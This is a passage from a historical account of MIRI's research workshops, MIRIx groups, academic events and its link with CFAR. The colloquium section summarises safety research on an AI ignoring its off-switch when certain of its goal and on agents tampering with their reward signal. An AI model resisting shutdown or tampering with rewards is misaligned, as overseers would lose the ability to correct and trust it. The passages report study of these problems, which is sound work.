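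Several people from Los Angeles went on to work with MIRI. Garrabrant joined its staff, and Demski became a paid associate in 2015 and a staff researcher in 2017. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Mennen among MIRI's participants at a July 2018 weekend for research interns. MIRIx does not deserve all the credit for this. Garrabrant and Demski had met at a LessWrong meetup, and they held their first workshop a month before MIRIx existed. Demski had also already attended a MIRI workshop and had published on logical probabilities in 2012. MIRI's money paid for meals, and its later job offers probably made more difference.

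### Cheap to start, hard to keep going

MIRIx cost very little. Volunteers organised the workshops and held them in universities and living rooms. MIRI's researchers had to do nothing except perhaps give a tutorial, which suited an institute whose staff were already short of time. However, this also left each group to solve its own problems.

One of these was dependence on a single person. Twelve of the 15 groups on MIRI's last list had only one contact. In March 2019 MIRI reported that the Seattle group was restarting, that two organisers in Vancouver were looking for more people, and that Daniel Hermann was starting a group in Irvine, California. MIRI presented all three as signs of growing activity, but the Seattle group had presumably stopped at some point.

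Groups also had to judge for themselves what was safe to publish. The Los Angeles organisers had ruled out practical questions about making a reasoner fast enough for the real world, because they wanted to follow MIRI's guidelines on avoiding work that might increase the danger from AI. When a reader asked whether these guidelines were written down, Demski said he didn't think so. The policy was to think hard about whether publishing would increase or decrease the risk and, as a rough rule, to hold back anything useful for AI in general. The reader objected that someone with an exciting idea has a strong motive to decide it is safe. None of the mathematics described here looks dangerous, but the objection was fair and Demski's rule did not answer it.

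The most common failing was probably reading without producing anything. MIRI's reviews counted groups, events and attendees but not results, so how many groups got past discussing papers is hard to know. MIRI's eventual advice suggests that many did not. Its *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written for MIRIx groups and released in March 2019, recommends spending fewer than half of meetings on existing material, and ideally fewer than a third. MIRI was sometimes asked how anyone could do real research in an afternoon when even a summer internship felt too short. The guide answers that people should stop thinking of research as studying first and contributing later, and should follow whatever confuses or interests them, going back to the papers when they need to.

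The field guide tells newcomers to ask "What are my questions in this field?", whereas the research guide advises them to start with textbooks. MIRI explained that it did not want to become a bottleneck. It compared the alignment problem to a solid iron cube one meter on a side, which about 150 people would be strong enough to lift, but only ten or so can get their hands on it. Local groups were supposed to let more people work on the problem.

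The practical advice for organisers is to start by trying to do research with one or two other people, then invite three to six more. The group should elect a president, so that someone has the authority to set an agenda. At each meeting, members write their questions on a board, split up to discuss them for 45 minutes, come back together to report, and take a break before starting again. Most conversations should be mainly between two people, one explaining an idea and the other trying to draw it out, with criticism held back until the idea is clear. Groups should add new members one or two at a time and be willing to turn people away. University groups need younger students ready to take over when the older ones graduate.

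Much of this sounds sensible, and readers on LessWrong praised the guide, one calling it "a great tutorial on how to run a research group". But MIRI offered it mostly as experience and described its own models of group dynamics as half-baked. The guide appeared almost five years after the scheme began, and by then MIRI's attention had moved elsewhere.

### How the scheme ended

MIRIx seems to have faded well before it closed. From early 2017 MIRI kept many of its new results private, so outside groups could not contribute to that research. It also began new lines of work that relied more on programming and were easier to hire for. When MIRI cut back its hiring as well, MIRIx lost most of its purpose as a way to recruit.

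A notice on MIRI's page for the scheme reads "MIRIx has been discontinued as of 2024" and thanks past organisers and participants. It gives no reason, though MIRI was turning away from research that year. The page still recommends the field guide to anyone who wants to run a research group.

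## MIRI's research workshops after 2013 and its events with academics

MIRI modeled its later events on its week-long workshop of September 2013. MIRI (2013) named 11 confirmed participants in advance and invited anyone with a strong mathematics background to apply. From 2014 to 2018 MIRI held 21 research workshops. It also tried to interest academics in its problems through a conference at Cambridge, a seminar at UC Berkeley and a three-week colloquium.

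### How a workshop ran

A typical workshop brought together about ten people in Berkeley, a mix of MIRI staff, past participants and newcomers. MIRI encouraged people to apply even if they could not make the date, so that it could tell them about later workshops long before announcing them publicly.

The weekend workshops of 2016 followed a routine that MIRI set out in *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. Doors opened at 10 a.m., and work began at 11 with a few short talks. Participants then listed topics and split into small, temporary groups. They could move to whichever group interested them, and everyone met regularly to discuss progress. The day ended at 7 p.m., after dinner. MIRI wanted the weekends to produce new results and collaborations, and left little time for presenting finished research. Attendance and food were free. MIRI also put people up in a hotel a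 block away when rooms were available, and reimbursed some of them for travel.

The May 2014 workshop led to a technical report. From 2015, participants mostly wrote up their projects as posts on MIRI's research forum. These included failures, such as the conjecture about proof length from that year's first workshop.

### The workshops year by year

The counts below come from MIRI's own list.

| Year | Workshops | Length | Subjects |
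|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 9 days | Several open problems, for veterans of earlier workshops |
| 2015 | 6 | 3 days | Decision theory (3), logical uncertainty (2), Vingean reflection (1) |
| 2016 | 10 | 1 to 3 days | Machine learning (3), the technical agenda (2), theorem provers (1), and four within the colloquium |
| 2017 | 3 | 2 days | The technical agenda, machine learning, and links with Paul Christiano's research |
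| 2018 | 1 | 3 days | Open problems in AI safety, for interns |

All nine participants in 2014 had attended earlier workshops. The six workshops of 2015 were for newcomers, and each covered one topic from the technical agenda. Four people from MIRI's very small staff (Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky) attended all six, which took 18 days that summer. MIRI also ran six research retreats that year.

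Besides those four, 40 different people attended the 2015 workshops. MIRI listed 26 of them under a university or college, and the rest came from companies such as Google and Ericsson, from research institutes, or from no institution. Ten of the 40 appear in MIRI's lists for later workshops, five of them only for workshops on machine learning. Ten is a slight undercount, because MIRI did not name the people at the 2016 colloquium workshops. Even so, a three-day introduction seems to have led only a few people into regular work on the agenda.

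In April 2016 eight people met to study how a theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks formal proofs, could model itself. That August MIRI held two workshops. The first was for veterans and concentrated on decision theory, especially the problem of logical counterfactuals. Seven of its nine participants worked for MIRI. Two weeks later 11 people met for MIRI's first workshop on machine learning. Only three were MIRI staff, and the others included researchers from Berkeley, Harvard and the University of Montreal.

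According to MIRI (2016), one subject of the machine learning workshop was "mild optimization", or how to build a system that pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes. Any measure of success is imperfect, and the action that scores highest may do so by exploiting a flaw in the measure. Jessica Taylor had proposed a system called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take. Its chance of causing a disaster is at most 100 times that of the trusted source. If a person's actions have a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit. At another workshop that December, participants compared quantilizers with regularisation, a standard way of stopping a learning system from fitting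 its data too closely.

MIRI also continued its older program. In November 2016, thirteen people, mostly veterans, met to work on the technical agenda. One of their questions was which decision theory an agent would end up with if it could rewrite its own. In March 2017, MIRI held a weekend on agent foundations for people with technical backgrounds who had not worked much with MIRI. A week later, 17 people attended a machine learning workshop that the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* helped fund. They included Daniel Hendrycks and Ethan Perez, who became well known for research on the safety of learning systems rather than for agent foundations.

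Ten researchers met that November to look for common ground between the agenda and the work of Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. The last workshop on MIRI's list, in July 2018, brought together 13 people, mostly interns from MIRI and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. MIRI and CFAR had begun their AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops that February.

### The Cambridge conference

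MIRI's most direct approach to philosophers was a May 2015 conference, Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI. It organised the conference with the University of Cambridge's philosophy department and Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. The Cambridge philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price were the lead organisers. MIRI, the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association funded the event, according to CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)*.

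The subject was agents whose expectations about their own decision affect how they decide. Suppose someone has put $100 in whichever of two boxes they think you are less likely to open. Once you become confident that you will open the left box, you have a reason to open the right one. Becoming confident of that gives you a reason to switch back. Philosophers disagree about whether people can sensibly assign probabilities to their own choices while still making them. For MIRI the question was also practical, because a program that can read its own code might prove what it will do before doing it.

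MIRI's *May 2015 decision theory workshop* (2014) lists 20 speakers. Thirteen were philosophers, including James Joyce of Michigan, Alan Hájek of the Australian National University and Katie Steele of the London School of Economics. Two were academic computer scientists, Joseph Halpern of Cornell and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook. The other five were three MIRI researchers, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, and Vladimir Slepnev, a Google employee who had been to a MIRI workshop.

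Afterwards MIRI (2015) counted at least six talks that directly discussed problems from its agenda. Five of the six it named were by those last five speakers. Soares spoke on what it means to ask "what if?" about a machine's choices, LaVictoire on programs that reason about each other's code, Fallenstein on trusting a smarter successor, Slepnev on logical counterfactuals, and Armstrong on how to choose when you don't know which of several identical copies you are. The sixth was Russell's public lecture on the long-term future of AI. Soares wrote that the academic decision theorists had received MIRI's ideas very well, but none of the six talks was by any of the 13 philosophers.

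The conference strengthened some connections. Two of the philosophers, Kenny Easwaran and Catrin Campbell-Moore, had been to MIRI workshops in 2013, and a third, Preston Greene, went to one in Berkeley the month after the conference. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher then at Oxford, attended another that August. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper by him and Soares defending MIRI's approach to decision theory. MIRI's list of papers from its 2015 research includes none by any of the 13 philosophers.

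Some computer scientists were already working on similar questions. Jan Leike, a doctoral student at the Australian National University, had attended MIRI's Oxford workshop in 2013 and came to one in Berkeley in June 2015. That month, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studied agents that are part of their environment and that act, observe the result and act again. Causal decision theory counts only what an action would bring about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence of but would not cause. An evidential agent can treat either its next action or its whole plan as the evidence, and the two can lead to different choices. Everitt and colleagues therefore found two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a series of choices, but only one for causal decision theory.

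### A seminar at Berkeley

In autumn 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Andrew Critch ran a ten-week seminar at UC Berkeley on Tuesday evenings, titled Provability, Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence. MIRI's *PDTAI* (2015) describes its subject as agents that can model themselves and others accurately. The seminar covered how such an agent should act if it comes across a proof about its own behavior or builds another agent to replace it, and how people should design it.

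Critch was working on one of these questions himself. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz had described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. This program can't be exploited, but it won't cooperate with an opponent whose code differs by even one character. FairBot and similar programs are more flexible, but their proof searches have no time limit. Critch proved the version of Löb's theorem for limited searches mentioned above, and used it to show that a wide range of programs with limited resources can also cooperate without being exploitable.

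The seminar brought MIRI's problems into a university, but its teachers worked for MIRI. Benson-Tilsen was a paid MIRI research associate, and Critch had joined MIRI's staff that September.

### The 2016 colloquium

MIRI's largest event with academics was the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which it hosted with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at its Berkeley office from 27 May to 17 June 2016. Ten members of MIRI had also flown to Oxford that May for a week-long workshop on controlling advanced AI, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016). The workshop covered policy and geopolitics as well as technical problems.

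Over 50 people from 25 institutions came to the colloquium, though the average on any day was 15, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). It had 17 talks and four workshops:

| Workshop | Participants | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 20 | How can people see why a system does what it does? |
| Robustness and error-tolerance | 14 | How can a system fail safely and visibly? |
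| Preference specification | 20 | How can people give a system the goals they really mean? |
| Agent models and multi-agent dilemmas | 20 | How should an agent allow for its effects on other agents? |

Most speakers came from academic computer science. Russell opened with a talk on the need to redirect AI research towards provably beneficial systems. Alan Fern and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University wanted AI systems to recognise situations their designers had not foreseen. Francesca Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, spoke about building moral priorities into machines. Critch's talk, on cooperation between programs that read each other's code, was probably the closest to MIRI's formal theory of agents.

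The workshop on preference specification drew the most interest. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, from Russell's group at Berkeley, gave a talk that week on whether a machine would let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the decision to an owner who knows which case is true, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average and is the robot's best choice. Waiting is still best if the owner makes the wrong call a tenth of the time, because it is then worth 5.

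The result changes if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10. Acting is worth 10 and waiting for the same fallible owner is worth only 9, so the robot has a reason to ignore the off-switch. Hadfield-Menell concluded that uncertainty about what people want makes a machine willing to accept correction. This problem appears in the agenda under error tolerance, but the solution came from ordinary game theory and did not need logical uncertainty or Löb's theorem.

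Tom Everitt spoke about another problem with reward. An agent that learns from a reward signal has a reason to tamper with it, since tampering is often the easiest way to get a high reward. Everitt suggested that the agent should instead treat the signal as evidence about which goals it ought to have, with a limit on its actions that removes the reason to tamper.

Several collaborations began at the colloquium. Leike and Everitt led work on games in which one player cannot see the reward, and a group including Owain Evans, Armstrong and David Krueger helped build test environments for safe behavior on a platform that OpenAI had released. MIRI's researchers also reported new ideas on logical counterfactuals. Attendees liked the event but thought it needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make any future colloquia shorter and more focused.

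### Recruits, co-authors and the people who stayed away

MIRI credited its 2015 summer events with two job offers, to Garrabrant and to Mihály Bárász. Bárász was a former Google engineer who had achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and was the lead author of the paper on programs that cooperate by proof. At the end of August MIRI (2015) announced that he would join in the autumn. In December it added that he had deferred until 2016, and in its review of 2015 it said only that he planned to join "at a future date".

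The 2015 workshops probably did little to help MIRI find Bárász. He had attended four of its workshops between 2012 and 2014, and he is not on the participant lists for the six in 2015. In a newsletter, MIRI (2015) credited both hires to its record fundraiser as well as the workshops. The fundraiser seems a better explanation of why MIRI could make the offers that year.

Workshops and visits more often led to co-authorship. Ramana Kumar, a Cambridge computer scientist, attended the Oxford workshop in 2013. He and Fallenstein later built a partial solution to the Löbian obstacle in HOL, an existing theorem prover. They specified an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that no task can be handed down the chain forever.

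Leike worked with Taylor and Fallenstein on an older puzzle from game theory, called the grain of truth problem. Two players meet repeatedly, and each tries to learn the other's strategy, starting from a set of guesses. A player can be sure of learning the true strategy only if it is in that set. But the other player is also learning and responding, and a strategy of that kind is usually too complicated to be among the guesses.

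The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program is likely to do, even when that program can consult the same device. A program could ask the oracle "am I more likely than not to output 1?" and then do the opposite of whatever the answer implies. In that case the oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong. With the oracle, players can reason about opponents as powerful as themselves, so each player's set of guesses can include the other's real strategy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented the paper at a leading AI conference in 2016.

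These co-authors were at the start of their careers. Established academics were more willing to support MIRI than to adopt its research agenda. Russell and Bart Selman of Cornell became MIRI's research advisers in 2015, and both spoke at the colloquium. But in August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell $5.6 million to start CHAI at Berkeley, where he pursued his own approach, in which machines learn what people want while remaining uncertain about it. He agreed with MIRI that advanced AI could be dangerous, but his research did not depend on MIRI's theory of agents.

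The written doubts were mostly about relevance and precision. Open Philanthropy's advisers, as described above, questioned whether topics such as decision theory would matter for safety. Richard Ngo raised a different problem in *Decision Theory for AI safety* (2018), the abstract of a talk at Cambridge. MIRI's functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its computation everywhere that computation might run, including inside someone's prediction of the agent. Ngo found this appealing but "underspecified". Applying the theory requires an account of logical counterfactuals, which is missing. MIRI knew about this gap and, in its review of 2015, called it a serious weakness in a related theory that was easier to formalise.

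Most established researchers chose problems like the off-switch problem, which a student could model in a few months with familiar tools, over problems whose basic terms still lacked definitions. MIRI's weekend workshops were good at introducing young mathematicians to the harder problems, but they could not offer them academic careers.

### The end of MIRI's team

Agent foundations was MIRI's main research focus from 2013 until 2017, when MIRI turned to new research that relied more on engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer work had largely failed. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, but did not try to expand the team.

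In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI improved, they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work could produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that separating made the most sense. They praised the team for "some stellar work over the years".

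One reader was surprised that MIRI had stopped sponsoring agent foundations research while campaigning for a halt to the development of advanced AI. The reader argued that the point of a halt is to use the extra time, and that someone would have to solve these problems anyway. A MIRI employee answered that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it good that the research existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research.

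The reader seems right that the research would be valuable during a long halt, but that does not mean MIRI was the best place for it. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than working for an organisation that had lost hope in their work. At that point, however, the team had not agreed on a leader or a common plan. Demski wrote that discussions about the decision, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He set up a page where individuals could fund him directly.

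### Who brings the field together now

Since 2024, Iliad, the nonprofit behind the Iliad Intensive, has played much of the role MIRI once had in bringing researchers together. Its main event, also called ILIAD, is a conference on the mathematics of alignment at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. The first conference, in late August 2024, was planned for more than 100 people, and the announced speakers included Garrabrant, Wentworth, Kosoy and Everitt.

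ILIAD is much like a larger MIRI workshop, with participants proposing and leading many of the sessions. Tickets are free, and some people receive help with travel. The second meeting, from 25 to 29 August 2025, again drew more than 100 people. It also added peer-reviewed proceedings, and the organisers invited researchers with provisionally accepted papers to give talks. This partly addresses the old complaint that nobody outside the community reviewed this work. For the third meeting, from 3 to 7 August 2026, ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 people.

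Besides agent foundations, ILIAD covers subjects such as singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, and methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A smaller series of conferences concentrates on agent foundations. The organisers of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited 30 to 40 people to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 3 to 7 March 2025 for talks and small-group sessions. They asked for papers and provided meals, but could not pay for travel or lodging.

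Iliad ran the next conference in the series at Carnegie Mellon from 2 to 6 March 2026. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned for about 35 people and called it the third. The first was presumably a 2023 conference that one reader of the announcement remembered fondly. Iliad's topics for 2026 include decision theory, world models and logical induction, which all come from problems in MIRI's technical agenda. They also include learning theory and causality, which were established academic subjects long before MIRI took an interest in them.

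A newer group, AFFINE, gives people much more time together. Its first seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, near Prague, and AFFINE paid for participants' rooms and food. Participants taught one another and spent much of the month looking for better ways to state the alignment problem, because the organisers thought nobody had yet stated it satisfactorily. Its announced mentors included Demski and Kumar, who both attended MIRI workshops in 2013, and Linda Linsefors, who attended the last one in 2018.

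## The Center for Applied Rationality and its ties to MIRI

MIRI's workshops taught participants about its open problems. CFAR's workshops taught reasoning to a wider public, but through most of the 2010s they also supplied MIRI with recruits. The two organisations shared many donors and, for a time, offices.

### Origins

Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI and often dismissed them. Rice and Naik recount in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* that Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013) since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to work on this problem.

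Salamon remembers the period as lonely. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she writes that in 2008 perhaps 20 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI, doing the equivalent of about five full-time jobs. At Yudkowsky's suggestion, she worked on CFAR to give these people a community where they would feel less isolated.

CFAR grew out of a week-long "minicamp" that opened on 28 May 2011. The announced topics were rationality, "awesomeness" and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. A longer boot camp ran from mid-June into August. In July the founders incorporated a nonprofit called the Feynman Foundation, usually known as the Rationality Group or Rationality Org. The Singularity Institute announced the present name in May 2012, and it became the legal name that July.

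Three more minicamps took place between May and July 2012. Julia Galef, who was president until the end of 2016, and Michael "Valentine" Smith joined that year. Andrew Critch, who later joined MIRI's staff and co-taught its Berkeley seminar, was also an early member.

### What the workshops taught

A standard workshop lasted four and a half days and cost $3,900. Usually 25 to 30 participants lived on site with the instructors, took small classes, practised in pairs and talked late into the evening. CFAR (2025) counts about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020. By Salamon's count, around 1,900 guests attended programs of at least four and a half days, with some people counted more than once.

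One class covered the "inner simulator", CFAR's name for the intuitive expectations that people can consult by picturing a concrete scene. For example, a student who plans to finish a thesis by June imagines that it is July and the thesis is unfinished. If this isn't surprising, the student asks what probably went wrong, changes the plan to prevent it, and imagines the scene again, repeating the process until failure would be a real surprise. The exercise is based on the idea that people often know more about their plans than they use when writing them down.

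Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a claim that would change their mind if it turned out to be false, and then they look for one they share. For example, two researchers may disagree about whether to publish a result because one thinks it would help others build dangerous AI and the other thinks it wouldn't. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about this, they can try to settle that question instead of arguing about publication in general. Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought double crux had helped MIRI's researchers work together.

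*Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) describes how Benya Fallenstein used goal factoring, which means listing what an activity does for you and looking for other ways to get each thing. MIRI wanted to hire Fallenstein, then a doctoral student in Vienna, but leaving felt untenable to her and she could not say why. After a July 2013 workshop, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, worked out what she disliked about leaving, found that she could fix those things, and took the job.

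CFAR also taught skills that required no interest in AI, such as tying a new habit to a specific trigger and spending five timed minutes trying to solve a problem before calling it hard.

### The argument that connected reasoning to AI safety

In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) argued that poor collective thinking held back AI safety more than a shortage of people who agreed that AI was dangerous. Persuading people might be enough if somebody already knew how to build a safe AI, but this was still a research problem, and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." She concluded that CFAR should teach general thinking skills to the people likely to work on the problem, rather than spread its own views about AI.

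She called this "Brier boosting", as opposed to the "signal boosting" of ordinary outreach. The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts by squaring the gap between the probability someone gave and what happened. If it rains, a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, and one who said 50% scores 0.25. Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments that lower scores are better, so boosting them would be undesirable. He also noted that the score depends on how one words a forecast. Someone who gives a basketball player a 90% chance on each of three free throws scores 0.03 in total if all three go in, but the equivalent forecast of a 73% chance that all three go in scores about 0.07.

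A more important question was whether able researchers needed this training. In the comments on Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016), one reader doubted that anyone who knew a lot about AI would be badly lacking in rationality. Another replied with the example of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who discovered the tendency to underestimate how long projects take and, by his own account, still fell for it. Kahneman had assembled a team to write school materials on judgment and decision-making, which guessed it would need about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years.

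The story shows that expertise does not protect people from such errors, and it suggests that training may not help much either. As a reader remarked, if CFAR could reliably prevent this error, it could make a fortune teaching software companies. Salamon's argument depends on workshops improving people's judgment as well as their motivation or career choice.

### Evidence that the workshops worked

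The *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR research associate Dan Keys, surveyed participants shortly before a workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, for workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 also filled in the second. Keys measured change in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

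Thirteen of 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount, and none got significantly worse. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions a help more than a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
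| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The logic puzzle was the study's only usable test of reasoning. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Keys gave the puzzle to half the participants before the workshop, and 34% got it right. He gave it to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw it twice, and 43% got it right. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance. His three other tests detected no bias in the group even before the workshop, so they could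 not show whether it had shrunk.

The study therefore says little about whether CFAR made people reason better, and Keys acknowledged that it had not concentrated on the accuracy of people's beliefs. It suggests that participants felt happier and more effective. Keys discussed four reasons to doubt even that:

- People may give the answers they think desirable. Keys was most wary of the questions on planning for obstacles and on emotions, because the workshop itself taught people which answer was better. Those questions lie behind the two largest gains in the table.
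- People who benefited less may have skipped the second survey. If all of them had stayed exactly the same, the true gains would be 69% of those reported. Keys thought the distortion was small, because people who answered late had gained almost as much as most of the others.
- People may have been improving anyway. However, those who answered after 15 months had gained no more than those who answered after six.
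- People may sign up when life is going unusually badly and then recover. Keys polled CFAR's staff, who thought that participants tended, if anything, to arrive at a high point.

A control group would have dealt with the last two doubts much better. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012 but decided against a larger one because it would have had to make some applicants wait a year.

The 2017 case studies looked for effects on existential risk, and many concerned MIRI. Most of MIRI's staff had been to a CFAR workshop. Soares estimated that what they gained from CFAR accounted for 5–10% of MIRI's research output. Jessica Taylor, who led its machine learning agenda, had planned to work at Google until she spent a January 2015 workshop thinking about her career. She estimated a 10–50% chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR, and thought CFAR had made her 15–20% more productive.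 Patrick LaVictoire guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect to be good at estimating such things.

CFAR also claimed some credit for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose January 2015 conference brought leading AI researchers together with people working on safety. Four of its five founders had attended CFAR workshops, and volunteers from the Boston rationality community did much of the work. After the conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research. Victoria Krakovna, one of the founders, guessed that without that community the institute would probably not have started in the same form, though some of the other founders would probably have pursued a similar project.

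These accounts are specific and often modest, but CFAR chose whom to profile, and the people profiled were estimating what they would have done otherwise. CFAR tried to be more systematic in its *2017 Impact Report*. It surveyed its alumni and counted a person as having a higher expected impact if their current path seemed valuable and substantially better than their old one, and if CFAR was responsible for a significant part of the change. By June 2017 it had counted 159 of 894 alumni, or 18%, though about half of all alumni had not responded.

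Fifteen of the 159 had worked at or with MIRI, and 28 had taken steps towards a career in technical AI safety but did not yet have a job or research record in it. Another 32 counted mainly because of their donations, for which the minimum was $5,000 or a plan to give 5% of income. Thirteen had gone to work with CFAR or with the summer programs for teenagers that developed around it. Those thirteen moves are a real effect of the workshops but weak evidence that the workshops help the wider world.

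CFAR also interviewed its most influential alumni and wrote profiles of 22. It judged that 13 had gained as much as a new employee would be worth to an organisation in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. All 12 who worked directly on AI safety knew about the subject before they came, and it was already a major focus for eight. So the workshops seem to have influenced people who were already interested more than they created new interest. By CFAR's own scoring, programs designed around AI were about three times as effective per participant as ordinary workshops, but they presumably also attracted people closer to working in the field.

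CFAR pointed out another gap. Because the method looked for successes, it would tend to miss people CFAR had drawn away from more valuable work.

According to CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019), 38 of the 66 technical researchers at MIRI and four other groups working on AI safety had attended some kind of workshop, and workshops had played a real part in at least 15 of those careers. CFAR conceded that its work had mostly benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thought little of MIRI's research should also think less of CFAR's impact.

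### Shared staff and money

CFAR's staff did much of their work for MIRI. They taught its summer fellows from 2015 and held a workshop for its researchers in November 2017. From 2018 they spent about a third of their time on workshops for programmers, which CFAR ran jointly with MIRI.

CFAR's funding strengthened its connection to MIRI. Salamon wrote in 2025 that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. Many participants also paid the workshop fee because they saw attending as a way to do more good. Although CFAR's public workshops were open to people with no interest in AI, it depended heavily on funding from people interested in AI.

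### The change of mission in 2016

On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would explicitly aim to help with AI safety. One reason was the argument about collective thinking. Another was that CFAR lacked a simple mission that outsiders could understand, and Salamon hoped for a change like the one that had made the old Singularity Institute better organised. She had also concluded that CFAR could do the most good per dollar by concentrating on people in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how thinking works.

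CFAR was already doing much of this. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute recommended a $111,757 grant to CFAR for a workshop for promising AI students, and in September 2016 CFAR ran a program for machine learning researchers. The announcement made public a priority that some of CFAR's leaders had held from the beginning.

In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, posted nine days later, Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up historically in several instances", above all with Smith and Galef. They had joined in 2012 intending to build a "cause-neutral" organisation, one that would teach rationality without favouring any particular use for it. Salamon put most such failures down to poor planning, comparing them to telling a friend that a project will be ready by Tuesday and then not finishing it. At the end of the month she succeeded Galef as president, and Galef went on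 to lead a project to help decision-makers improve their thinking.

Salamon promised that CFAR would keep part of what people valued in cause neutrality. It would give participants all the information they would want, including facts that might lead them to conclusions its staff thought wrong. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers with differing views and avoid any method that would work less well if participants knew the reasoning behind it.

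Some readers were relieved that CFAR was being open about its aims, but others objected. Several told Salamon that they too cared about AI safety and therefore wanted CFAR to stay neutral, so that wary people would still come. One such wary reader of *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* had enjoyed a workshop that May and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", given the staff and offices they shared. Another worried that participants would feel pressure to accept that AI safety was important without thinking it through, and proposed a new organisation for AI while CFAR carried on as before.

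A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 minicamps made the most detailed case against the change. He argued that if nearly everyone CFAR employed, taught and socialised with believed that AI was the top priority, they would be tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported this belief. Results would also do little to correct them, because people outside the field cannot easily tell whether the danger from AI has fallen, whereas anyone can check whether the planet is warming. He accepted that CFAR should run some seminars for AI researchers, but thought that devoting everything to them would make even the AI work worse. He had once hoped to see rationalist mayors and Olympic athletes, but after five years he saw some happy families, an annual party and a couple of research institutes whose success nobody could measure.

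Others replied that the institutes had achieved more than this, and pointed to the Future of Life Institute's conference. One argued that an openly committed group can plan together in ways a neutral one cannot, because its members can rely on each other to share the goal. Salamon responded to a separate worry that CFAR would drop its public workshops. She said they would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent rationality community and partly because it needed the fees.

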